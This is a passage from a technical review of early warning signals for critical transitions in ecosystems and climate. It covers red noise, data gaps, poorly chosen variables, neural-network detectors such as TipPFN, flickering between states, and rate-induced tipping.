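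These results assume that the noise stays white and keeps the same strength. If σ doubles while k stays at 0.78, the variance quadruples, just as it does between c = 1 and c = 2.5 with constant noise. The autocorrelation does not change, so analysts usually look for a rise in both indicators before they suspect slowing. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes stress that this is a practical concern in a changing climate, because rain and temperature may themselves become more variable. When a push test is impossible, they recommend comparing the variance with independent records of such disturbances.

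Requiring both indicators to rise does not help if the noise becomes more persistent. Weather often is persistent: a dry week tends to follow a dry week. The usual model of such red noise gives the disturbances a decay rate θ of their own. Morr and Boers (2024), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, write out the resulting autocorrelation over a time Δt, which in the notation used here is

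(k·e^(−θΔt) − θ·e^(−kΔt))/(k − θ)

Swapping k and θ changes neither this expression nor the variance. Suppose both rates start at 0.78. If the pasture's recovery rate k falls to 0.19, the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.82 to about 0.95 and the variance rises about 6.5-fold. If instead the weather becomes more persistent and θ falls to 0.19, both indicators rise by the same amounts, although the pasture is no closer to collapse. If the weather becomes less persistent, it can hide a real loss of stability. *Critical Slowing Down in Bifurcating Stochastic Partial Differential Equations with Red Noise* (2025) extends the false-alarm result to systems spread out in space.

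Morr and Boers avoid this problem by computing the autocorrelation at three time lags and finding the values of k and θ that best fit all three, or by fitting k and θ to the whole power spectrum. In their tests, these estimates anticipated transitions significantly better than existing methods. But the symmetry remains, so the fit yields two rates and someone must still decide which belongs to the system. Morr and Boers assume that the faster rate belongs to the disturbances, which is reasonable for weather acting on a forest but less obviously so for slow ocean cycles acting on a fishery.

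The indicators can also fall before a shift. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Watson, 2019) describes valleys that become narrower and steeper as conditions change, instead of flatter. The ball then returns faster after a small push, so variance and autocorrelation decrease, even though the edge of the valley is closer. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes therefore advise testing for a trend in either direction unless a model of the system predicts which one to expect. Testing both directions detects more transitions, but it also picks up more trends that arise by chance.

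### Gaps, outliers and new instruments

The usual way of filling in missing values can create a false warning signal. Suppose the pasture stays at c = 1, with a true lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.46, and every second measurement is missing. Filling each gap with the average of its neighbours raises the autocorrelation to 0.75, most of the way to the value at c = 2.5. If gaps become more common over time, perhaps because a sensor is failing, the filled record shows a convincing but false loss of stability. The regression of Smith and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses the actual time between measurements, so the gaps don't need to be filled.

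Leaving the gaps open causes a subtler problem. Liu, Morr and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators*, note that one missing value removes one point from the variance but two pairs from the autocorrelation, so the two statistics no longer describe quite the same data. Outliers bias the results more systematically, because a stray spike is largely unrelated to the measurements on either side. It therefore lowers the autocorrelation and makes the system look more stable than it is.

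Liu and colleagues also undermine a common check. Analysts often estimate the recovery rate from both the variance and the autocorrelation, and take agreement between the two estimates as a sign that the theory applies. But estimating it from the variance requires knowing the strength of the noise, which analysts usually estimate from the autocorrelation. In any long record without gaps, the two estimates therefore agree almost automatically, whatever process produced the data. In shorter records, the difference between them depends mainly on the first data point.

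In satellite data on vegetation, the two estimates agree less well for dense forests than for shrubland. Missing data could explain most of this difference, because forests lie under more cloud and their records have more gaps. Liu and colleagues simulated identical dynamics for every type of vegetation, deleted the same share of values as was missing from the real records, and largely reproduced the pattern. The weaker agreement is therefore poor evidence that forests fit the theory badly. Raw variance still contains separate information about the noise, most of which is lost in the converted estimate.

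New instruments can also shift both indicators. Measurement error adds to the variance and lowers the autocorrelation. If the error is as large as the true fluctuations, the pasture at c = 1 shows an autocorrelation of 0.23 instead of 0.46. Replacing the sensor with a perfect one would double the autocorrelation and halve the total variance. Seeing the two indicators move in opposite directions should make an analyst suspicious.

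### Measuring the wrong variable

A perfect record may still miss the slowing if it follows the wrong quantity, because usually only one combination of a system's variables (its slow direction) recovers more slowly. The results in Masuda's paper on networks imply that, close to the threshold, the variance of any single variable is roughly

v²·s²/(2k) + a part that stays bounded

Here v is how much that variable moves along the slow direction, and s is how strongly the disturbances push the system along it. If either is close to zero, k can fall a long way without visible effect.

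Both cases occur in the example of Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*. Their model contains juvenile prey, adult prey and a predator that eats only the adults. As the predator's death rate rises to about 0.553, the system reaches a fold and the predators collapse. Boerlijst and colleagues simulated 60,000 units of time at each death rate and used the last 50,000 for the statistics, so a shortage of data cannot explain what they found. They varied which populations the random disturbances affected:

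| Disturbed death rate | Signal in juveniles | Signal in adults or predators |
|---|---|---|
| Juveniles only | yes | no |
| Adults only | no | no |
| All three, independently | yes | no |
| All three, identically | no | no |

The predator population never shows a warning signal, even though it is the one about to collapse. In the model's equations, the slow direction at the fold consists almost entirely of a change in the juveniles. When they shift by one unit, predators shift by about 0.09 and adults not at all. Variance scales with the square of the shift, so the predators' variance grows by less than 1% as much as the juveniles'. Disturbing the adults does not push the system along the slow direction at all. Disturbing all three populations identically pushes it only about a tenth as hard as disturbing the juveniles alone, because the pushes from the juveniles and the predators nearly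 cancel.

This is a problem for fisheries, where surveys often count only the older fish. Boerlijst and colleagues found the same lack of warning with persistent noise, at the model's other fold, and in a much larger published model that tracks body size. They take this as a sign that such cases are not extremely rare, but a handful of models cannot show how common they are. Their example is consistent with the theory of critical slowing down. The juveniles do recover more and more slowly, and a survey that counted them after a bad season for juveniles could detect this.

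In less extreme cases, the signal is present but late. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, study a measured quantity that mixes a variable approaching a fold with another that fluctuates steadily and has nothing to do with it. The variance of the mixture is

σ₁²/(4√μ) + σ₂²/(2β)

where μ is the distance to the fold, σ₁ and σ₂ are the strengths of the noise that reach the measurement through each variable, and β is the recovery rate of the steady one. The first term grows without limit, so a signal must eventually appear. Suppose monitoring starts at μ = 0.5, β is 1, and the alarm goes off when the variance is 50% above its starting value. Without the steady variable, that happens at μ = 0.22. With equal noise in both variables it happens at 0.10, and with ten times as much noise in the steady one at about 0.0001. In practice, random fluctuations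 would very probably have tipped the system before then.

The mixture also makes forecasts inaccurate. With equal noise, an analyst who mistook the measured quantity for the critical variable would infer from the 50% rise that the remaining distance was 0.22, when it was actually 0.10. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal is not evidence of safety. They give velocity in a system with inertia as another example of a poor choice of variable, because its variance stays constant as the system approaches the fold, while the variance of the position grows.

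If researchers can record many variables at once, they may be able to calculate a better one to follow. In *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*, Lohmann and Gottwald (2025) take a large collection of recorded states and link them, with stronger links between more similar states. They then model a walker moving at random along these links. Some patterns in the walker's location fade quickly and others slowly. The slowest pattern reflects rare jumps between the two valleys. Once the threshold is close enough, the second slowest reflects slow recovery within the valley that is about to disappear. This second pattern assigns a number to every state of the system, and the variance and autocorrelation of that number serve as the warning.

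The method gave strong signals in simple models with two valleys and in a global ocean model whose Atlantic overturning circulation can collapse. But the data sets typically contained about 10,000 states, and Lohmann and Gottwald chose by trial and error how many outliers to remove. The recorded variables must also include some that take part in the slowing, so the method would not work on a survey that had never counted the juveniles.

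## Machine-learned detectors of approaching transitions

Variance and autocorrelation each reduce a section of a time series to one number, and both mostly reflect the recovery rate k. A neural network can take in the whole section and learn which patterns tend to come before a transition. Training one requires many thousands of examples, and no one has records of that many lake collapses, so researchers train these networks on simulations.

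For the pasture with a capacity of 10, researchers could simulate many runs in which grazing pressure c rises towards the fold at 2.604, cut each run off before the collapse and label it "fold". They would label runs in which c stays at 1, or rises only to 2, "no transition". A neural network turns each run into a probability for each label, and training adjusts its weights until the probabilities fit the labels. A network trained only on this pasture might be useless for a lake, so the training set needs many different systems.

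### Naming the coming bifurcation

Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) argued in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* that made-up systems might be enough to train a detector. Near a bifurcation, even complicated systems follow one of a few normal forms, so a large library of random equations should contain something like the dynamics of any real system close to tipping. They generated random two-variable systems and simulated runs heading for a fold, a Hopf or a transcritical bifurcation, or for no bifurcation. They then trained a network to sort the runs into these four classes using only data from before any bifurcation. On simulated runs not used in training, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of transitions caught, was 88% with 1,500 data points and 84% with 500.

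The formulas for variance and autocorrelation hold only for small disturbances y, because they leave out terms in y² and higher powers, which describe the shape of the valley away from its floor. As k falls, noise carries the system further from the floor and these terms matter more. Bury and colleagues expected the network to detect the effects of these terms and use them to identify the bifurcation. But the terms can't distinguish a fold from a transcritical bifurcation, because both normal forms give exactly dy/dt = −ky − y² around the stable state. To tell those two apart, a network must also use how the fluctuations change along the record, since k falls along a different curve before each.

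The network was tested on 268 records from three models and three real systems, none in the training library. A common score for such tests is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen record approaching a transition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record that is not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network clearly beat variance and lag-1 autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons, and it usually identified the right type of bifurcation. In a predator-prey model, for example, it identified a Hopf bifurcation even though autocorrelation fell beforehand.

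In the other two comparisons, the network did no better than the classical signals. In a model of disease and vaccination, all three methods were barely better than chance when given the number of infected people. The share of people in favour of vaccination did carry a signal in that model, so the network could not make up for a badly chosen variable. On records of ancient climate shifts, the network only matched autocorrelation. The real records were also a favourable sample, because Bury and colleagues chose systems in which earlier studies had already reported slowing down.

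Others soon built similar detectors. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues trained a network on simple theoretical models and applied it to real shifts ranging from rapid climate change to population collapse (*Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, 2022). Zhuge, Li and Chen instead predicted where the tipping point lies, including from irregularly spaced measurements (*Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, 2025).

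### TipPFN: estimating the distance to the threshold

*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) presents TipPFN, a much larger network that also estimates how far away the threshold is. TipPFN can take in up to 16 variables at once, and the main tests used at most 128 time steps. A user can add example runs from the same system for which the distance to the threshold is known at every step, and TipPFN uses them without retraining.

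The network outputs a range of likely values for the relative distance Λ, now and at later time steps. Λ is 1 at the driver's starting value and 0 at the bifurcation. For a pasture that starts at c = 1, Λ is 0.38 at c = 2 and 0.06 at c = 2.5. The network predicts Λ in the form tanh(5Λ), which spreads out the values near the bifurcation. This quantity falls only from 1.00 to 0.95 as c rises from 1 to 2, then drops to 0.31 at c = 2.5.

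To train TipPFN, Sevinchan and colleagues generated about 270,000 random two-variable systems, much like those used in 2021, and connected each to 14 more variables through a random network. TipPFN was given a random selection of the variables. The driver stayed constant in a fifth of the runs and stopped short of the threshold in roughly another quarter.

TipPFN was tested on 12 simulated systems and three sets of real recordings. Three of the simulated systems had the same types of bifurcation as the training data, five were more realistic models with bifurcations, and four tipped because conditions changed too fast. Averaged over all 15, TipPFN's AUC was 0.66 without examples and 0.84 with two, compared with 0.57 for the trend in variance and 0.60 for the network of Bury and colleagues.

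Much of that lead came from information the other two methods did not have. In the simulations, the 14 extra variables responded directly to the driver and to Λ. On the five realistic models, a linear fit to those variables typically explained 93% of the variation in Λ, against 18% for the system's own two variables. TipPFN could therefore estimate Λ almost directly from its inputs, while the other methods received only one variable. Sevinchan and colleagues report this in an appendix, where they removed the leaked information and repeated the tests. The overall AUC with two examples fell to 0.64, and the lead over the 2021 network shrank from 0.23 to 0.04. The table gives averages over the systems with bifurcations.

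| Simulated systems | Variance trend | Network of Bury and colleagues | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three training types, with leak | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Three training types, leak removed | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Five realistic models, with leak | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Five realistic models, leak removed | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

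(The variance scores differ mainly because the repeat used a longer window for variance.)

Without the leak, TipPFN still does best on the types of bifurcation it was trained on, but a simple trend in variance beats it on the more realistic models. On one of these, the pasture with a capacity of 10 written in other units, the variance trend scored 0.99, the 2021 network 0.97 and TipPFN 0.92 with two examples. A network can improve very little on variance when the fold is clean and the noise is steady. TipPFN's apparent success with rate-induced tipping also disappeared, although the non-tipping runs for those systems changed at the same time.

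The repeat is somewhat unfair to TipPFN, which had learned to rely on the extra variables and might do better if trained without them. Sevinchan and colleagues also point out that in practice people often know something about the driver. A lake manager, for example, may well have figures for nutrient inflow. But a fair comparison would then give the classical methods those figures too.

The leak did not affect the real recordings, where results were mixed. On 116 epileptic seizures in 18 patients, and on a combustion chamber that develops violent pressure oscillations, every method scored between 0.44 and 0.57. TipPFN did better on the combustion chamber when given more examples, all of which ended in a transition. Its best result on real data was on laboratory populations of water fleas with a shrinking food supply, where it had at most 16 measurements per record. It scored 0.50 without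 examples and 0.83 with two, while variance scored 0.54. Examples simulated with a model matched to the experiment worked about as well as real ones.

### Why the training simulations matter so much

As the water fleas show, a detector can gain from examples that closely match the system, but poorly matched examples can make it perform worse. Sevinchan and colleagues gave TipPFN two examples from a system with the same basic equations but different parameters and differently connected extra variables. In simulations that still had the leak, the average AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.57, below the 0.70 it reached with no examples. A lake manager who supplied the history of a neighbouring lake's collapse might therefore get a worse forecast than by supplying no examples.

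The 2021 network was also retrained on TipPFN's simulations, with its architecture unchanged. This lowered its AUC by about 0.1 on the three basic bifurcations but raised it by 0.2 on one of the rate-induced systems.

In *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025) tested transfer directly for dry grasslands, where vegetation forms patches and the simple bifurcations can be a poor guide. They simulated three systems on a grid: a minimal vegetation model, a stochastic Ginzburg-Landau model and the Ising model of a magnet. Half of the training runs had no transition, a quarter had an abrupt one and a quarter had a continuous one. The networks' inputs were statistics of each run, such as variance and measures of spatial structure.

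Networks did very well on the system they were trained on. On other systems, their performance ranged from almost as good to no better than guessing. Swapping the training and test systems could also change the result sharply. Training on the vegetation model and testing on the Ginzburg-Landau model worked much better than the reverse. Dylewsky and colleagues suggest that the warning signs are stronger in the Ginzburg-Landau model. A network trained on it would then learn to detect strong signs and miss weaker ones elsewhere. If so, it is safer to train on systems with weak signs, but this is still a guess based on only three systems, and nobody knows beforehand how strong the signs in a real grassland will be.

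*Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* (Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network trained only on the Ising model transferred well to some systems and poorly to others. It reached AUCs of up to 0.94 on a model of vegetation and water and up to 0.97 on a model of sea ice. On abrupt shifts in four large climate models, its AUC ranged from 0.90 to below 0.5. The low scores are hard to interpret because the team picked the shifts for their abruptness, and some may not have been critical transitions.

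Networks can also learn features unrelated to the system. The 2021 network trained on records from which a particular smoothing filter had removed the trend. In 2022 Fabian Dablander and Bury himself pointed out that the network needs records that have gone through such a filter, even if they had no trend to begin with. In *Reply to Dablander and Bury*, Bauch and Anand agreed that the network had learned features of the filter as well as the bifurcations, and advised using the same filter for training, testing and application.

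Checking that real measurements resemble the training data does not guarantee that a detector will work on them. Sevinchan and colleagues compared segments of the combustion-chamber recordings with their simulations. Every segment of 64 steps or more fell within the normal range of the training data, yet TipPFN's predictions for that system were close to chance.

Such detectors are therefore most useful when researchers know roughly what kind of dynamics to expect but not the parameters, and can measure several variables that take part in the critical slowing down. Researchers with an accurate model of a lake, for example, can calculate its threshold and hardly need a detector. If they have no idea how the lake works, they cannot tell whether the training simulations resemble it.

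### Non-tipping examples and false alarms

Training runs without a transition matter as much as runs with one. Suppose every run without a transition came from a pasture with c fixed at 1. The network could then get a perfect score by raising an alarm whenever recovery slows at all. Such a network would also raise false alarms for a pasture where c rises to 2.5 and stays there, and for the pasture with a capacity of 5, which has no fold.

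This problem affects published scores. In both the grassland study and the Ising study, the runs without a transition stayed far from the threshold. The high scores therefore show that the networks can distinguish systems near a threshold from systems far away, but not that they can identify which approaching systems will tip. TipPFN's tests on systems with bifurcations were harder because they included runs in which the driver approached the threshold and stopped short.

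Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that these classifiers remain prone to false alarms, especially outside their training set, and that operational use would need a representative set of non-tipping examples. They also question what it means when a network gives a probability of 1 well before a transition. For example, a grazed pasture may never tip if the farmer removes half the animals next month, and the record so far could not have revealed that. An estimate of the distance to the threshold, like TipPFN's, avoids this difficulty because it can be correct whatever the farmer does next.

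Nobody has a good estimate of how often these detectors would raise false alarms in routine monitoring. Sevinchan and colleagues tested TipPFN on six real records without giving it examples. It signalled instability two minutes before a power-grid failure became apparent, but in a climate record from the end of greenhouse Earth, its output crossed the alarm level only after the shift. The tests included no matching set of uneventful records, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

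Even a low false-alarm rate could make most alarms false in monitoring, because transitions are much rarer there than in most tests, where often about half the records come from systems that tip. Suppose a detector catches 90% of approaching transitions and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other systems. If 10 out of 1,000 monitored lakes are about to tip, it will flag 9 of them along with 99 lakes that are not, so only one alarm in twelve will be correct.

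## Flickering between alternative states

The theory of slowing recovery assumes that disturbances are small enough for the system to stay near its valley floor until the valley has almost disappeared. Larger disturbances can push the system over the hilltop into the other valley while both valleys still exist, and later ones can push it back. Ecologists call these repeated jumps flickering. They can begin long before the fold, when recovery has slowed only moderately.

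### How the balance shifts

If random disturbances to the pasture with a capacity of 10 have a constant strength σ, the long-run probability of finding a given amount of vegetation is proportional to e^(−2V/σ²), where V is the height of the landscape at that amount. The following shares of time are for σ = 0.5, with vegetation unable to fall below zero. Each valley's depth is measured from its floor to the hilltop between the two states.

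| Grazing pressure c | Depth of vegetated valley | Depth of overgrazed valley | Share of time overgrazed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.11 | practically zero |
| 2.2 | 1.09 | 0.32 | 0.2% |
| 2.35 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 40% |
| 2.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 99% |

The vegetated state exists until c reaches 2.604, but with this much noise the pasture spends almost no time in it at c = 2.5. At c = 2.35 the recovery rate in the vegetated state is still 0.30, eight times its value at c = 2.6, so extremely slow recovery would come too late to serve as a warning.

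These are long-run shares, which can take a very long time to emerge. The average stay in a valley grows exponentially with its depth, and at c = 2.35 it exceeds 1,000 units of time in either state, so a record of 200 units would probably show only one of them. Flickering shows up in a record only if the noise is strong enough, and the driver slow enough, for several crossings to happen while both states exist. With much stronger noise, the two states blur into one broad spread.

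### Marks in the data

Jumps between two states leave two peaks in the distribution of measurements, and they inflate the variance. If the states lie a distance D apart, the system spends a share q of its time in the new one, and it fluctuates with variance s² around either, then

variance = s² + q(1 − q)D²

For the pasture near c = 2.35, D is 5.9 and s² is about 0.41. Spending 1% of the time in the overgrazed state adds 0.35 to the variance, nearly doubling it. At q = 50% the variance is 9.2.

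Rare visits to the new state give the distribution a long tail in that direction. With these numbers, skewness towards the new state is greatest when q is only about 2%. It then weakens, disappears at 50%, and reverses towards the old state when q is higher. Skewness can therefore be shrinking while the variance is still rising.

Autocorrelation again depends on the sampling interval. Suppose a lake jumps at random between two states and stays in each for 20 days on average. The jumps alone produce a correlation of 0.90 between measurements one day apart, but only 0.05 between measurements 30 days apart. If the lake's ordinary fluctuations had a correlation of 0.4 over 30 days, autocorrelation would fall in monthly samples once the jumps dominate, but could rise in daily samples.

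Averaging over time hides most of this flickering. Shi, Serdukova and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric early warning indicator from stochastic separatrix structure*, modelled algae under Arctic sea ice, which can be almost absent or in bloom under the same growth conditions. As conditions improve for the algae, the distribution goes from one peak to two and the system jumps between the two states, but the long-run average rises smoothly because the algae gradually spend more time in bloom.

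Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer (2013), in *Flickering as an early warning signal*, compared flickering with slowing down in a model of phosphorus in a lake:

dP = (a − bP + r·P⁸/(P⁸ + 1)) dt + σP dW

In the model, phosphorus (P) enters the water at rate a, leaves through flushing and settling at rate b, and returns from the sediment at up to rate r once the water contains enough of it. Random disturbances are proportional to P. In 200 simulations with weak noise (σ = 0.05) and 200 with strong noise (σ = 0.25), a rose from 0.25 to 0.75 over 2,000 time steps. The early-warning indicators were computed in windows of 200 steps.

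When noise was weak, the standard deviation, autocorrelation and skewness all rose before the shift. When noise was strong, only the standard deviation rose before flickering began, at around step 800. All three then climbed steeply, and skewness peaked and declined while the standard deviation was still rising. In this model, the clear-water state disappears when a reaches about 0.66, at roughly step 1,650, so flickering began about 850 steps before the fold. These patterns are medians over 200 runs, but a lake manager can observe only one. In single runs, autocorrelation and skewness changed erratically, and only the standard deviation was very useful.

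Dakos and colleagues also strengthened the noise while holding phosphorus inflow constant. The lake flickered again, and the indicators rose much as before, although autocorrelation began to fall when the noise became very strong. Flickering therefore doesn't establish that the driver is approaching a threshold, because more variable weather alone could also cause it.

### Reading a potential from a histogram

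If probability depends on the landscape, an analyst can run the calculation backwards. Solving the relation above for the height gives

V = −(σ²/2)·ln p + a constant

where p is the measured probability density. In the pasture at c = 2.35, the density in the trough between the peaks is about one eightieth of the density at either peak. The natural logarithm of 80 is 4.4, and multiplying by σ²/2 = 0.125 gives a hilltop 0.55 above the valley floors, as in the table. Without σ, the histogram yields the shape of the landscape but not its scale.

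The risk of a jump depends most on the hilltop, where data are scarcest. Of 1,000 measurements spread over a long record of this pasture, only about five would fall between 2.5 and 3.5, around the dividing point at 3.06.

Livina, Kwasniok and Lenton (2010), in *Potential analysis reveals changing number of climate states*, turned this idea into a procedure for counting states:

1. Take a window of the record and smooth its histogram into a continuous curve.
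2. Take the negative logarithm of that curve.
3. Fit polynomials of order 2, 4, 6 and so on, and keep the last one before the fitted curve turns downwards at the far ends, since no ball would stay in such a landscape.
4. Count one state, plus one more for every pair of inflection points.
5. Move the window and repeat.

Step 4 counts a flattening of the slope as a state, even if a ball would not rest there. This helps the method detect changes quickly, but a count of two states does not always mean there are two valleys.

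Livina and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with one to four valleys, and it counted them reliably in windows of about 400 points. They then applied it to temperature records from two Greenland ice cores, which show the abrupt warmings of the last ice age known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events. From 60,000 to about 25,000 years ago, the method mostly found two states, one cold and one warm. After that, but before the coldest part of the ice age, it found only one. They infer that the warm state had lost its stability, so later warmings could not last. Calcium measurements from one of the cores gave the same result.

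The events were on average 2,800 years apart, so even the longest window, 20,000 years, held only about seven, which is just enough judging by the artificial data. For the end of the ice age, the method found up to four states. Livina and colleagues think this is probably an artefact of a climate with two states around a moving trend.

That artefact arises because the method assumes that the landscape hardly changes within a window, and here it does change. The method also assumes that one variable describes the system, that the noise is white and equally strong in every state, and that no regular outside force acts on the system. In the lake model of Dakos and colleagues, noise grows with phosphorus, so the histogram gives a distorted landscape. The method still located both states fairly well when the driver caused the flickering, but only well inside the range where both exist. When growing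 noise caused the flickering, the method also showed several valleys that were not there. Dakos and colleagues knew beforehand which two states to look for.

### Lake Erhai

The best-known field report of flickering comes from Lake Erhai in China. *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition* (Wang and colleagues, 2012) used the remains of diatoms, algae with glassy shells, in the lake's sediment. The species in each layer reflect the state of the water when the layer formed, so a core can show what the lake was like before anyone monitored it. The mix of species shifted abruptly around 2001, as the lake became rich in nutrients and algae.

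For 10 to 30 years before that, the variance rose while autocorrelation and skewness fell, and the distribution had two weak peaks. Slowing recovery would normally raise autocorrelation, so Wang and colleagues concluded that relatively large disturbances had been driving the lake back and forth between its two states. Such flickering would be expected to lower autocorrelation in a record with widely spaced samples.

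Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013) objected in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift* that the results may reflect how the data were processed more than the diatoms. They accepted that some sediment records may show flickering but questioned whether this one does. Wang, Dearing and colleagues (2013) answered them in the same issue, in *Wang et al. reply*.

Sediment records in general are open to this kind of objection. Young mud near the top of a core is less compacted, so a slice of a given thickness covers fewer years than one further down. Interpolating to one value per year therefore smooths the older part of the record most, which makes variance rise and autocorrelation fall towards the present even in a lake that never changed. These are two of the three trends reported from Erhai, so without a separate check on the processing they are weak evidence of flickering.

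### Droughts at the end of the green Sahara

A climate record from southern Ethiopia shows visible jumps, so its evidence depends less on statistical trends. Northern Africa was much wetter until about 5,500 years ago. Trauth, Asrat and colleagues (2024), in *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)*, studied sediment from the Chew Bahir basin, where a high potassium content indicates dry conditions. They counted at least 14 dry events towards the end of the wet period, each lasting 20 to 80 years, and seven very wet events from about 6,000 years ago. A climate model produced similar swings, and the same basin went through a very similar transition about 380,000 years ago.

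Trauth and colleagues interpret the dry events as flickering and as possible early warnings. But the events recur every 160 years, give or take 40. Random jumps out of a state whose stability isn't changing would be much less regular, with intervals whose spread is about as large as their average. The regularity suggests that a cycle controlled the timing, either alone or by periodically making it easier for noise to trigger the events. The climate model's swings are about 150 years apart, so such a cycle could arise within the climate itself.

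The order of events is also uncertain. Trauth and colleagues find the tipping point hard to date, and in one analysis they put it at about 7,000 years ago, before the flickering. In that case, the flickering could not have warned of the transition. *Rapid termination of the African Humid Period triggered by northern high-latitude cooling* attributes the abrupt end to an external trigger rather than a slow approach to a threshold.

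### Two peaks without two stable states

A regular cycle can produce two peaks by itself. A quantity that follows a smooth seasonal wave changes slowly near its highest and lowest values and quickly in between, so it spends 59% of its time in the top and bottom fifths of its range and only 13% in the middle fifth. Applying the formula for V to it would give two valleys, although the system has none. In their 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues therefore advise accounting for seasons before interpreting peaks as states.

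An alternating driver has the same effect. Suppose a farmer on the pasture with a capacity of 5, which never has two stable states, switches between herd sizes that give c = 1.45 and c = 1.60. If each herd stays long enough, the histogram peaks near 2.5 and 1.0 units of vegetation. Plotting vegetation against grazing would distinguish this case from one with two stable states, because each peak would appear at a different level of grazing instead of both appearing at the same level.

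Mixed data sources are harder to spot. If two instruments contribute the same number of readings, and each set is normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the combined data have two peaks once the instruments' averages differ by more than two standard deviations. Plotting a separate histogram for each instrument, laboratory or site is a simple check.

Some two-peaked distributions reflect real dynamics but do not indicate two stable states. *Mapping the distinct origins of bimodality* uses a standard model of two competing species to separate two mechanisms. Noise can switch the system between stable states, or one peak can come from a long transient, in which the system lingers in a state that is not stable.

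Surveys of many places at one time can also suggest two stable states where there is only one. In *The Origins of Transient Bimodality*, Öcal, Sukys and colleagues (2026) simulated populations that all start with 100 individuals and shrink at random to zero. When the decline speeds up as numbers fall, some populations reach zero while others have barely started to shrink, and few are in between. The distribution temporarily has two peaks, even though zero is the only stable state. Öcal and colleagues expect this whenever departure times from the starting state vary by more than the typical time spent between the peaks. A survey of degrading pastures could therefore find some vegetated and others bare, even though all are heading towards the same state.

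Repeated returns to earlier states are stronger evidence than two peaks in the data, since these populations never return. The returns should also happen without a matching change in the driver. Chen, Dong and colleagues still regard controlled experiments as the gold standard for identifying alternative stable states in *Inferring alternative ecosystem states with field survey data*, although these take a long time because ecosystems settle slowly.

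### A warning from inside the unwanted state

Flickering reveals the state a system would enter if it tipped, which slowing recovery does not. When a lake turns turbid for a month and then clears, its manager learns what the other state looks like and that the lake can still return from it.

But by then the lake has already been turbid for a month. If the state itself is harmful, as when a bloom of toxic algae closes a water supply, the first switch is the event the manager wanted to avoid. The system may also stay in the new state. At c = 2.5, the pasture's vegetated valley is 0.14 deep and its overgrazed valley is 0.86 deep, so a pasture that becomes overgrazed will on average stay that way far longer than it would have stayed vegetated. If the disturbances then weaken, it may not switch back at all.

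## Tipping caused by the speed of change or by noise

Strong disturbances can push a system out of a state that is still stable, as in a lake that flickers between two states. A fast-changing driver can do the same by moving the stable state faster than the system can follow. In both cases, the recovery rate k, measured with the driver held fixed, can stay constant until the system tips.

### A valley that moves too fast

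A short equation from Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, shows how speed alone can tip a system:

dx/dt = (x + rt)² − μ

Here μ is a fixed positive number and r is the speed at which the driver changes. With the driver frozen at time t, the system has a stable state at x = −rt − √μ and an unstable one at x = −rt + √μ. Both move towards lower x at speed r. The distance between them and the frozen system's recovery rate both stay at 2√μ, so the frozen system never gets closer to a bifurcation.

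To see whether x can keep up, follow the valley as it moves. Let y = x + rt, which is the position relative to the midpoint between valley floor and hilltop. Then dy/dt = dx/dt + r, which gives

dy/dt = y² − (μ − r)

This is a fold, with μ − r as the distance to the threshold. While r is below μ, the system settles at y = −√(μ − r), a constant distance behind the valley floor at y = −√μ. At r = μ this resting position disappears. If the driver keeps moving faster than that, the system drops further and further behind, crosses the hilltop and never returns. For μ = 1:

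| Speed r | Resting position y | Distance behind the valley floor | Recovery rate around the resting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.71 | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | −0.32 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | none | grows without limit | none |

The critical rate is μ because the ball rolls fastest on the steepest part of the slope, halfway up, where its speed is μ.

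The system recovers if the driver exceeds the critical rate only briefly. At r = 1.1, a ball that starts on the valley floor takes 8 units of time to reach the hilltop, and it rolls back if the driver stops before then. At r = 2, it takes only 1.6 units. An earlier disturbance that has pushed the ball to y = 0.5, three-quarters of the way from the valley floor to the hilltop, lowers the critical rate from 1 to 0.75.

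Ashwin and colleagues also derive that a system lags behind its moving stable state by roughly r/k, where r is the speed of the driver and k is the system's recovery rate. Slow recovery therefore matters here too, even if k stays constant, because a system with a small k cannot keep up with a fast driver.

Whether variance and autocorrelation give a warning depends on how the driver speeds up. If r rises slowly towards μ, recovery around the resting position slows as it does before any other fold, and Ashwin and colleagues expect the usual methods to work. If r stays at 0.9, neither indicator has a trend, although driving the system 12% faster would tip it. If r jumps from 0 to 1.1, recovery doesn't slow until after the jump, when the ball is already being left behind.

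### Peat that heats itself

Rate-induced tipping does not require a second stable state. Microbes that decompose peat give off heat, and warmer peat decomposes faster. If the air warms slowly, the peat loses carbon gradually and the heat escapes. If it warms quickly, much of the carbon is still there when decomposition speeds up, and the soil can heat itself faster than it cools. Luke and Cox named this the "compost-bomb instability". Their model has a single stable state at every fixed temperature, as *Excitability in ramped systems* points out, but the soil still releases a short burst of carbon when warming exceeds a critical rate.

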